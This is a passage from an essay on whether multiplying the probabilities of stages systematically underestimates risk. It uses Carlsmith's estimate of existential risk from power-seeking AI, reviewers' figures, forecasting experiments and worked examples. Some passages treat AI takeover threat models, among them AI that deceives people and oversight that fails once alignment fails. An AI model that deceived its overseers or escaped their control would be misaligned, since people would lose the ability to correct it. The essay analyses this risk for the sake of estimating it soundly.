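The third was expert opinion, the closest thing to a diary. Bensinger said he was commenting mainly because effective altruists had a record of understating AI risk in public. In 2017 he had guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a drastic, permanent loss from unsolved technical problems with AI above 10%. Shah doubted this and offered to bet. They settled on a survey, and a month later another commenter, Ryan Carey, compared the safety researchers' estimate of about 30% with about 3% for a group of other estimates, in which he included Carlsmith's. The researchers' figure was a bit lower than Bensinger had expected, or at least differently distributed.

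A figure of 30% from people who work on the problem is a reason to doubt 5%, and it didn't come from Carlsmith's stages. But people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety. Carlsmith mentioned this selection effect, and Max Daniel explained it in more detail. If everyone's estimate is the truth plus some random error, the people with the highest estimates will choose the field, so we should adjust their average downwards. Daniel added that the correction might go the other way if some people are quicker to notice warning signs. The survey's question was also broader than Carlsmith's, which covered only power-seeking systems and stopped at 2070. I think the survey is a reason to go somewhat above 5%, but a poor reason to go anywhere near 95%.

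Another commenter, Pablo, asked Bensinger for the probability he thought the evidence warranted, so that readers could judge whether the gap was big enough to suggest a mistake in method. Bensinger considered AI that could match top scientists in at least two unrelated hard sciences. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 95% if such systems were roughly as opaque as those of 2020 and the world order hadn't already been upended. He thought both conditions were probable, but had no unconditional figure he felt as confident about. His total is clearly much higher than Carlsmith's 5%, but the 95% can't be compared directly with that figure because it leaves out both the date and the chance that the conditions hold.

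Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to Bensinger's remark that a 5% chance of disaster is no more confident a claim than a 95% chance. He said that most events as specific as AI permanently disempowering humanity don't happen, so if one special argument is the only reason to take this one seriously, people have to ask how likely that argument is to be right. He also thought the argument really was conjunctive. He acknowledged that stepwise estimates can be too low when the stages share a common cause, but thought a critic who sees such a cause should argue about it directly.

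### Pace's objection to the method

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, went further than Bensinger and said that the method seemed likely to "obscure truth". His model of good work was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in Pace's view takes one simple argument and tests it from every angle until he finds out whether it holds. Pace thought that six steps were harder to get right than one. He suspected that attaching probabilities to the steps removed most of the tools Bostrom used to catch his own mistakes, even if it seemed to make the task easier. He looked for a comparable six-step estimate by writers he admired and couldn't find one.

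Carlsmith replied that his aim was humbler than Bostrom's. He wanted to put an existing argument into a form that people could disagree with in detail. He also thought one could read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an argument with several steps and no numbers, which left readers unsure how likely Bostrom thought the conclusion was. Pace's search has the same weakness, because people rarely attach numbers to any argument, long or short. Pace later agreed that he had overestimated how much weight Carlsmith put on the figures.

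Carlsmith asked both critics to be more specific. He asked Bensinger which premises he would change and which catastrophes the premises didn't cover, since he doubted that unlisted routes made up more than half of the risk. He told Pace that he expected people with very different totals to disagree mostly about the premises, rather than accept his stage probabilities and object only to multiplying them.

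### What happened when critics gave numbers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and Carlsmith collected their probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), which he later extended. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also disagreed about individual stages. On premise 3, Thorstad gave 0.1% and the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave 75%.

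Kokotajlo's case is the most useful because he also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. He gave the six stages 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He moved from Carlsmith's 5% to 44% by disagreeing about the premises, and from 44% to 65% for other reasons, including some deference to more pessimistic people. This fits Carlsmith's prediction, though the comparison slightly favours that prediction because a reviewer who fills in six boxes is bound to express most of his disagreement in them.

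Soares made the case against the method in more detail in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each stage a probability of about 50%, so the total for n stages tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these, and Soares feared that Carlsmith's probabilities were mostly a result of the fallacy.

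This objection applies to all the stages at once, as a claim that the error is spread across them should, but the evidence for it is weak. An honest forecaster with good reasons for 5% would also give an estimate between 1.5% and 12.5%. Carlsmith assigned his stages probabilities from 40% to 95% and explained his reasoning for each.

Soares also tried both lists himself. On the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then filled in the six-premise version quickly and got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that even he hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy, and it is some evidence that longer lists give lower answers. But the drop was only eight points, and the disagreement was more than seventy. Most of that disagreement came from his belief that AI would arrive sooner, that making it safe would be harder, and that governments would waste any warning they got.

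Carlsmith also raised his estimate. In May 2022 he added a note to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that put it above 10%, at least double the original. The note contains only the new total. In his replies to Soares he had said he might raise premise 5, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may be more likely to lose control completely than he had assumed. If that were the only change, premise 5 would have to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the product to 10%. If he spread the change evenly over the six premises, their geometric average would only have to rise from 61% to 68%.

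Bensinger's feeling that 5% was too low therefore matched Carlsmith's later judgment, at least in direction. This is mild support for Bensinger, but it doesn't show that his diagnosis was right, because Carlsmith could have changed his mind about AI without changing his method.

### What the critic still owes

A critic who can't name a stage can still be asked for a rival total, the evidence for it, and the average stage probability that it implies. To find that average, one takes the nth root of the total, where n is the number of stages. For a list of six it comes out as follows:

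| Rival total | Average needed for each of six stages |
|---|---|
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 25% | 79% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 77% | 96% |

The average lets us judge how much errors spread across the stages could explain. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five premises, and leaving the sixth at 95%, raises his total from 5% to 12%. Adding twenty points to each raises it to 25%. A critic who thinks the right answer is 12% can reasonably say that the stages are all a bit low without naming a particular one. A critic who thinks it is 50% or more is claiming errors too large to describe that way.

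A rival total can even show which stages are in dispute, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. Anyone who puts the probability of Carlsmith's catastrophe above 40% has to reject his 40% for both premise 3 and premise 5, or else find enough probability in routes to catastrophe outside his list. Similarly, if the traveller arrives by noon on 75% of days, and good records show that her first train is punctual on only 60%, then on at least 15% of days she arrives by noon although the train was late. She and her friend haven't thought of the taxi yet, but they now know to look for something like it.

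Applying this to Bensinger gives the answer that Carlsmith had asked for. Carlsmith's premises 2 to 6 multiply to about 8%, his chance of catastrophe once APS systems are feasible. Bensinger's figure was above 95%, for a somewhat different kind of system and under his two conditions. If the two cases are close enough to compare and the list of premises covers the main routes to catastrophe, Bensinger has to put each of the five premises above 95%. That includes the premise about the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power, which Carlsmith put at 40%. Bensinger could defend his higher number with arguments about how AI systems learn their goals, and Carlsmith could answer them.

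## How much presumption the record of stepwise estimates supports

A critic could keep a record of how estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of stages turned out. If most were far too low, a reader would have good reason to doubt the next one before looking at any of its stages. The strength of this presumption against it should depend on how often such estimates go wrong, in which direction and by how much.

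The ideal record would be a long list of stepwise estimates collected before anyone knew the outcomes. In *Multiple stages of fallacy*, AronT claims that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, and is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct. But AronT also says that several people have claimed the record of such estimates proves this, and that AronT has never seen good evidence for it. The existing evidence is indirect.

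### Stages that share a cause

AronT mostly blames the conditional probabilities. When several stages depend on the same underlying fact, success at one should make a forecaster much more hopeful about the next, and AronT thinks people nearly always underestimate this effect.

Suppose a building firm has to meet six deadlines to finish a bridge on time. The client thinks the firm is equally likely to be good, with a 90% chance of meeting each deadline, or bad, with a 30% chance. Her probability for any single deadline is therefore 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. But a good firm finishes the bridge on time 53% of the time and a bad one almost never does, so the right answer is about 27%. Each deadline the firm meets is evidence that it is good, so her probability that it will meet the next one, given that it met the earlier ones, should rise from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and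 90%.

If the client knows all this but raises each figure only half as far as she should, she gets 12%, less than half the right answer. So a forecaster can honestly say that her numbers are conditional and still produce an estimate that is much too low. The size of the error depends on how much of the client's uncertainty is about the firm. If she knew it was a middling firm, with a 60% chance at each deadline whatever had happened before, 4.7% would be correct.

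AronT looked for shared causes behind the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI risk gave for his six premises. AronT converted each probability into a logit (the logarithm of the odds, which spreads out figures close to 0% and 100%) and calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for each of the 15 pairs of premises. Enough of the correlations were positive that the pattern was statistically significant on a simple test.

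AronT suggests general beliefs that could produce the pattern. Someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas of life may think both that safe AI will be hard to build and that a failure would quickly get out of hand. Someone who thinks society handles bad incentives poorly may expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them.

AronT also tells readers to put almost no trust in the test, which treats the 15 correlations as independent when they aren't. AronT left out one anonymous reviewer and had to spread some of Nate Soares's combined figures over several premises.

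The test's more basic limitation is that it compares the reviewers with one another and not with what happens. It suggests that people bring a general outlook to every stage. If that outlook is too optimistic, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe will be much too low, and if it is too gloomy, much too high. Thorstad's 0.1% and Kokotajlo's 75% for premise 3 can't both be close to the truth, but the correlations don't show which is further off.

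AronT also relies on a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If a simple procedure produces a list of statements and the reasoner assumes that all the earlier ones are true, then as the list grows it comes to trust the procedure about the next one, even if the statements have no logical connection. This supports the claim that people should become more hopeful as they imagine more stages succeeding. But the theorem describes the long run, so it doesn't show how much a forecaster with six stages should raise the probability of the sixth.

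### One famous miss

The best-known case of a stepwise estimate going wrong is Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. If that figure was four times too low, the real chance was 8%. For someone who had picked out Silver's forecast in advance, Trump's nomination would have favoured 8% over 2% by 4 to 1.

Yudkowsky picked out the Trump case in 2016, when Trump was well on his way to the nomination. Anyone who looks for stepwise estimates that missed will find some whether or not the method is biased, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters see some of their 2% events happen. So the Trump case is much weaker evidence than 4 to 1, though it can still illustrate how a forecaster goes wrong.

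Kaufman made a related complaint when he defended his cryonics estimate. Yudkowsky had offered two examples, Silver's and Kaufman's own, and Kaufman thought it would take many more to work out whether the method helps or hurts. His online shops don't provide that evidence, because a shop can measure the kind of rates that he had to guess. He ended by asking readers for other cases of people using the method, successful or not. A hundred would help a lot, if someone chose them before the outcomes were known. If the estimates were all about 2.6%, about three of the events would happen if the estimates were accurate, and about ten if they were four times too low.

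Strong forecasters also use stages, as AronT concedes. One commenter on Carlsmith's draft report wrote that better forecasters often break questions down this way, although the longest chain the commenter could remember using had four steps. The commenter explained that people overrate the chance of dramatic events, such as a border clash turning into a war, and that asking how likely each link is, given the previous one, leads them to a lower, more sensible figure.

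If that is right, the lower answer is usually better, at least in geopolitics. But the commenter gave no scores, and good forecasters might do well for other reasons. Testing this would require comparing how well the same people forecast with and without stages.

### Judging the whole by feel

Psychologists have tested how well people judge combinations of events without multiplying. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single simple event and a gamble on a series of such events. For example, someone might choose between drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red and drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time. The second gamble can look better because 90% is high, but its chance of winning is only 48%.

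Bar-Hillel's data supported the hypothesis that people's estimates for a compound event stay too close to the probabilities of its parts. People therefore overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, asked people about repeated and one-off events, some causally linked and some not. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations, so there is little reason to expect a single correction factor to fit them all. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that when people had more experience of the component events, their estimates followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. Someone who knows a lot about each stage may therefore still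 overestimate the probability that all of them will happen.

This doesn't show that multiplied estimates are accurate, since the participants weren't multiplying. It does weaken one common argument against them, in which a critic who feels that the chance is about 20% takes a stepwise estimate of 5% as a sign that multiplying pulled the answer down. We should expect the same gap if the 5% is right and the critic has made the mistake Bar-Hillel studied. The argument works better when the outcome can come about in many ways, because then the critic's own estimate may be too low as well.

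### Breaking a question into parts

Other experiments compare breaking a question into parts with answering it directly. The closest to a stepwise estimate is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, which reports two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general knowledge questions. The students gave some probabilities directly. For others they considered a related event and gave conditional probabilities, which the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more consistent than the direct ones when the questionnaire was repeated, and more accurate under a rule that penalises the squared distance between a probability and the truth.

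This is good evidence for using conditional probabilities, but the usual way of combining them counts both the case where the related event happens and the case where it doesn't, as in adding the taxi to the traveller's 36%. A stepwise estimate normally leaves out the second case, so it lacks some protection that the students had against unlisted routes. The students were also answering questions that already had short answers.

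The largest experiment here, in MacGregor and Armstrong's *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), tested estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. They recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and gave them ten questions, such as how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. They randomly assigned each person either to guess the answer directly or to estimate several components, which were then multiplied together. The table gives the typical error as a multiple, so 2 means a typical answer was half or double the right one.

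| Question | Right answer | Error of direct guesses | Error when multiplying parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17 | 10 |
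| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Multiplying helped on five of the six questions with very large answers, although the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be chance. Of the four questions with smaller answers, it helped only on the one about the coin, and for Argentine immigrants it made the typical error nearly ten times as large. MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed earlier studies. On six questions with very large answers that people disagreed about, multiplying cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, it raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

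They concluded that breaking a question into parts helps when the answer is an extreme number that people are very unsure of, and when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The immigration question failed the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the answer. Critics can fairly ask whether a stage such as "it will be much harder to build safe AI systems than unsafe ones" is any easier to judge than whether there will be a catastrophe. If it isn't, estimating it separately may not help much.

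MacGregor and Armstrong mention that a number can also be extreme by being tiny, such as the chance of dying from botulism next year. They expected people to guess too high for numbers like that, but didn't test this. If the same pattern holds for probabilities, multiplying would help most with the remote events that forecasters and their critics argue about.

There was also no sign in the experiment that multiplying makes answers too low. At least three quarters of the people who multiplied parts overestimated the figure for shoes, and the same was true of the figure for Argentine immigrants. Quantities differ from probabilities in that a factor like "pairs of shoes per person" can be greater than 1. But the result fits the idea that whether the answer is too high or too low depends on the errors in the parts.

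MacGregor and Armstrong also warned about errors that go the same way. If two parts are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. MacGregor's review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors. AronT's argument and the experiments agree on this point. Six stage probabilities that are each 20% too low, for instance, give a product about a quarter of the correct value.

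Evidence on forecasts of real events is thinner. According to *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an online review, researchers have rarely compared forecasts built from parts with those of a control group that judged the question as a whole. The successes it cites involve series of figures over time. For example, people forecast better when they estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately and then combined them. Those parts are not events that all have to happen, so the results provide little evidence about stepwise estimates.

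A more recent experiment did use real events and a control, but its forecasters were language models, AI systems that generate text. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave 100 yes-or-no questions to four models from 2024. The questions came from forecasting sites and economic data, and the answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt only asked for a probability. One of the 37 other prompts told the model to identify the key events behind the outcome, estimate the probability of each, and combine those estimates while considering how probabilities compound.

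That prompt made almost no difference. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The break-into-events prompt scored 0.007 worse than the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two similar prompts, which asked the models to split the question by time period or into smaller components, also had no significant effect.

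The average forecast is more relevant to the multiple-stage fallacy. If telling a model to multiply events made its forecasts too low, the average should have dropped, but it was 46.0%, against 45.3% for the control. The forecasts moved further from 50% by an average of about three percentage points, but in both directions.

The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues is a weak test of what people do with long lists of stages. The models could list any events and did not have to multiply the probabilities of a chain of necessary stages. Most of their forecasts were also near 50%, far from the small numbers that critics complain about, and models have improved a great deal since 2024. Still, the experiment made the kind of comparison that critics of the method need, and it found no tendency toward lower estimates.

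### What the presumption is worth

The evidence supports a mild presumption that a long stepwise estimate is too low, mainly when its stages share a cause and the forecaster guessed the numbers. The bridge example shows that AronT's mechanism is real, and the reluctance to write down probabilities near 100% is real too. But nobody in this debate has measured how often these errors occur, and the experiments don't show that multiplying generally gives low answers.

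Even a strong presumption moves a low estimate less than people tend to assume. Take a stepwise estimate of 2.6%, and suppose a reader thinks it is equally likely to be sound or four times too low. If it is four times too low, the right answer is 10.4%. Her probability should be the average of the two:

0.5 × 2.6% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 6.5%

These inputs are illustrative. No study supports even odds, and the factor of four is roughly the combined error from six stages if each estimate is a fifth too low. The table shows how the 2.6% changes with other inputs.

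| Chance that the estimate is too low | If it is 2 times too low | If it is 4 times too low | If it is 10 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 6.5% | 14% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 24% |

A reader who is 90% sure that the estimate is ten times too low would still put the event's probability below one in four. If she thinks there is an even chance that the estimate is unsound, she can reach 50% only by believing that the right answer in that case is about 97%. That is a strong claim about the event itself, and the general record of stepwise estimates could not support it.

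Part of this adjustment should be made to any estimate of 2.6% that the reader trusts as little as this one, even a guess. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that 2.6% is sound, a 25% chance that it is four times too low and a 25% chance that it is four times too high. She has no view about which way it errs, but her average is still 4.1%, because raising 2.6% to 10.4% adds more than lowering it to 0.65% takes away. Only the rest of the move, from 4.1% to 6.5%, comes from thinking that stepwise estimates in particular run low.

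A reader should also make this adjustment only once, no matter how many critics cite the "multiple-stage fallacy". The forecaster may already have made part of it, as Carlsmith tried to, so applying the full adjustment to Carlsmith's 5% estimate may correct for the same bias twice.

Whether the adjustment changes a decision depends on how close the estimate is to the threshold. Kaufman's threshold for signing up for cryonics was about 3%. Someone with the same threshold and an estimate of 2.6% should sign up if she accepts the presumption in the example, which raises her estimate to 6.5%. The same presumption would raise Kaufman's own estimate only from 0.07% to about 0.17%, so he still would not sign up.

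## Stating the charge so that it can be checked

A critic who wants to move an estimate further than the general record justifies has to find a fault in that particular estimate and say which of Yudkowsky's three errors it is. It can be hard to tell which one applies.

Even the diagnosis of Silver's forecast changed between versions. Yudkowsky's original post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, says that overlooked routes don't appear to have played a critical role in it, but the later version on Arbital uses the forecast as an example of overlooking routes. The two versions also divide the market's figure differently. The post gives guesses of 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention, while Arbital reverses the two numbers. Both pairs multiply to 72%, so the market's figure alone couldn't show which of Silver's last two stages was further off.

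### Missing conditioning

A critic who thinks that the estimator ignored links between stages should name the shared assumption that links them and give new numbers. In the bridge example, what links the six deadlines is the quality of the building firm, which the client thinks equally likely to be good (90% at each deadline) or bad (30%). After one success, the chance that it is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

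and the chance that it meets the second deadline is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Repeating this gives the whole list:

| Deadline | Chance that the firm is good, if it met all the earlier ones | Chance that it meets this one | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% |

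There is a shorter way to the same answer. If w is the chance that the firm is good, p and q are the chances that a good and a bad firm meet any one deadline, and n is the number of deadlines, the total is

w × pⁿ + (1 − w) × qⁿ = 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%

against the 0.6⁶ = 4.7% that she started with. The client can now argue about three inputs instead of about a fallacy. She might reply that the firms on her shortlist are all much alike, which would shrink the correction. In each row below, the average for a single deadline is still 60%.

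| Good firm's chance at each deadline | Bad firm's chance at each deadline | Chance of meeting all six |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 40% | 13% |
| 90% | 30% | 26.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% |

The same arithmetic shows a mistake people can make when they pool opinions. Suppose one adviser tells the client that the firm is good and another tells her it is bad, and she trusts them equally. If she averages their probabilities for each deadline and then multiplies the six averages, she gets 4.7%. If she instead multiplies each adviser's six probabilities and then averages the two totals, she gets 26.6%, which is correct if one adviser is right about the firm and she can't tell which.

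A shared cause can also lower the total. For two stages, the correction to unconditional multiplication is w(1 − w) times the product of the gaps between good and bad firms' chances of success at each stage. With the first two deadlines that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, the difference between 36% and 45%. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on getting more reliable probabilities out of language models, derives a version of this formula for two factors with one hidden cause. Now suppose that the second deadline is a safety inspection, which a good firm passes on schedule 40% of the time because it won't cut corners, and a bad firm 80%. The second gap becomes −0.4, the correction becomes −0.06, and the chance of meeting both deadlines is 30% instead of 36%. So a critic who thinks the estimate is too low has to argue that the shared cause helps at both stages, not just that the stages are correlated.

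*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), on estimating how far to trust the conclusions of AI agents, makes the same point in both directions. It adds that unconditional probabilities alone determine only a range for the overall probability. Six stages at 60% each are compatible with any overall probability from 0% (if the events never all occur together) to 60% (if they always do).

The paper also notes that when the conditional probabilities are exact, their product doesn't depend on the order of the list, so an estimator can check an answer by reordering the list and estimating again. Suppose the traveller ignores the change of platform and estimates that her first train is punctual on 60% of days, and the second on 75% of the days when the first is. Both are then punctual on 45% of days. Working backwards, she estimates that the second train is punctual on 60% of all days, and the first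 on 60% of the days when the second is, which gives 36%. The mismatch shows her, without a critic's help, that one of her answers has left out the link between the trains.

In extreme cases, ignoring conditioning can make an estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. One commenter in the debate over the fallacy imagined a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, so are the rest. Someone who multiplies 1/3 by itself 100 times would instead get about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

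The blogger Rohit Krishnan has faced this kind of argument. His essay *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* proposes a "Strange equation" for the danger from AI, modelled on the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations we might detect in our galaxy. Krishnan multiplies nine probabilities: that an AI is really intelligent, has goals of its own, can act in the world, is uncontrollable, is the only one of its kind, has an alien morality, improves itself, deceives people, and develops fast. He treats the nine as independent because an AI could have any one of these properties without another. For instance, it could improve itself but develop slowly.

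Readers objected that an uncontrollable AI with its own goals would deceive people more or less by default, and that an AI which develops too fast for people to react is probably improving itself. One reader thought the second link alone might raise Krishnan's answer tenfold. Krishnan replied that the factors were somewhat linked but that this made little difference in his rough calculations, and that anyone who assumes strong enough links is "effectively assuming the conclusion". He suggested that another reader set the factors that seemed dependent to 100%. He grants in the essay that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", a lesson he takes from finance, but says his equation is about AI smart enough to worry about, not all-powerful AI.

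He has a point about the extreme case. In the last row of the table of firms, where a good firm never misses a deadline, the total is 50% because the client thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm is good. Similarly, the 1/3 in the jar example is the chance that the jar is blue. When a critic says that one hidden fact settles every stage, the six-stage question becomes a one-stage question about that fact, and she needs evidence for the probability she gives it. If her only reason for believing in the hidden fact is that the outcome seems likely, she has assumed the conclusion.

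But this is no defence against a critic who claims a moderate link and can support it. Showing that each property can occur without the other isn't enough either. A good firm can miss a deadline and a bad one can meet it, yet the client's answer was still too low by a factor of more than five. Krishnan's suggested remedy doesn't fit, because partly dependent stages rarely deserve 100%. If the client had left the first deadline at 60% and set the other five to 100%, her answer would have risen from 4.7% to 60%, which is further above the right answer than 4.7% was below it. To press the charge against his equation, a critic would have to say how probable deception is *given* an uncontrollable AI with its own goals, and then do the same for the other links.

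Krishnan's main defence is that people who keep the other factors in mind while estimating each probability will account for the dependence between them. The backwards test is one way to check how well people do this in their heads.

Two charges against other estimates come closer to what is needed. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Yudkowsky's post worked out that Kaufman's 2011 figures gave only about a 3% chance that freezing him, and keeping him frozen, would go well. If it did go well, there ought to be some explanation besides luck, such as cryonics having become large and successful. In that world, one of Kaufman's biggest obstacles, that nobody ever develops the technology to read a frozen brain, should be less likely. The commenter identified the shared cause, an affected stage and the direction of the error, but gave no new numbers. If success at freezing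 made every later stage certain, Kaufman's total would rise from 0.2% to at most 3%, about his threshold for signing up. So this link can't by itself take him clearly past the threshold unless it also raises some of the freezing stages.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) supplies the numbers, in a comment on a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Their paper describes four layers of protection against AI destroying humanity: technical limits stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI, a ban stops people from building it, the AI's goals keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Disaster requires all four to fail. If someone who knows nothing about the matter gives each layer a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of disaster is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

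Grossi objects that the best way of overseeing powerful AI will probably use AI, and that this kind of oversight can't work if alignment has already failed. If half of the possible methods are of this kind, oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%, and the answer rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) This charge can be checked because it includes a specific link, the stage it affects and a new total. A forecaster could reply that the 50% for oversight was already conditional on alignment having failed, so halving it counts the same failure twice. That reply is good if the forecaster considered AI overseers when choosing 50%, but not if they gave every layer 50% for lack of a better estimate, and we can ask them which they did.

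### Unlisted routes

Here the critic names the route and estimates how much of the outcome's probability runs along it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write a total as the part that passes through the listed chain plus the part outside it, which nobody may drop without assuming that it is zero. If a share s of the outcome's probability lies outside the chain, the chain accounts for the other 1 − s, and so

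total = product / (1 − s)

The traveller's chain gives 36% and the taxi adds 10 points, so the taxi's share is 10/46, or about 22%, and 0.36 / 0.78 gives back the 46%. With a product of 5%, different shares come out like this:

| Share of the outcome outside the chain | Multiply the product by | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| 25% | 1.3 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 75% | 4 | 20% |
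| 90% | 10 | 50% |

These corrections are smaller than critics usually suggest. If the listed routes to an outcome account for only half of its probability, the estimate is too low by a factor of two. Carlsmith doubted that unlisted routes made up more than half of the risk he was estimating, and if he was right, including them would raise his original 5% to at most 10%. To raise it to 50% on this ground alone, a critic would have to argue that the listed routes account for only a tenth of the risk.

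She must be careful about what her percentage is a percentage of, because two claims that sound nearly the same in conversation can give very different results. If a quarter of the event's total probability lies outside the chain, a 5% estimate becomes 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. If the event has a one-in-four chance of happening when the chain fails, the estimate becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29%.

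The route must also add to the probability of the outcome. It must lead to that same outcome and skip at least one listed stage, and the critic can count only the occasions when the chain would have failed. Being able to take a taxi on days when the trains run perfectly adds nothing to the traveller's chances.

An estimator can head off the charge by writing the extra route into the formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by adding up two paths:

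p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that someone develops transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. The outcome is a disaster if that AI is badly aligned with human interests (p₃), or if it is well aligned but people can't correct it (p₄). Suppose, for illustration, that p₃ is 50% and p₄ is 20%. The second path then raises the chance of disaster by a fifth. A reader who thinks the second path deserves more weight can increase p₄ and recalculate.

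The possibility that there are routes nobody has thought of is harder to handle. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest adding a catch-all for other ways in which humanity might survive, but Grossi shows that the result then depends heavily on what the catch-all contains. If it has a 50% chance of failing, the 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the 6.25% falls to 0.39%. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, though both reflect the same ignorance, and Grossi concludes that no particular number or range for the catch-all has a sensible basis.

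Leaving out the catch-all amounts to setting it at zero, though, which has no better basis. In practice, the estimator should say how large a share he would find believable, as Carlsmith did, and a critic who wants a larger share should describe a route that would justify it.

### Middling numbers

The charge that a forecaster has avoided high probabilities is the hardest to check, because each stage may contain only a small part of the error. The simplest test is to merge two neighbouring stages into one, ask the forecaster for a new estimate of its probability, and compare that with the product of the original two. By the chain rule, they should match. If the forecaster gave 80% to each of two stages, which makes 64% for the pair, and now gives 75% to the merged stage, the estimates are inconsistent.

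The comparison doesn't show which answer is wrong. Bar-Hillel's gamblers overestimated the chance of several things all happening, so the 64% might correct an error in the 75%. Asking her for the chance that something goes wrong in at least one stage doesn't settle this, because people underestimate that chance for the same reason.

The test works best when people have kept records of the merged stage. A shopkeeper may know how often the bread arrives before opening time but not how often the van leaves late or meets traffic, so the merged figure deserves more trust. A forecaster who has better records for the parts should keep the parts and lower the merged figure.

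Kaufman describes a similar check in his reply to Yudkowsky. If someone gives a 50% chance that "we go to war", 50% that we go to war with Russia and 50% that we go to war with China, the estimates are consistent only if any war would be against both countries. Otherwise, the chance of war must be more than 50%.

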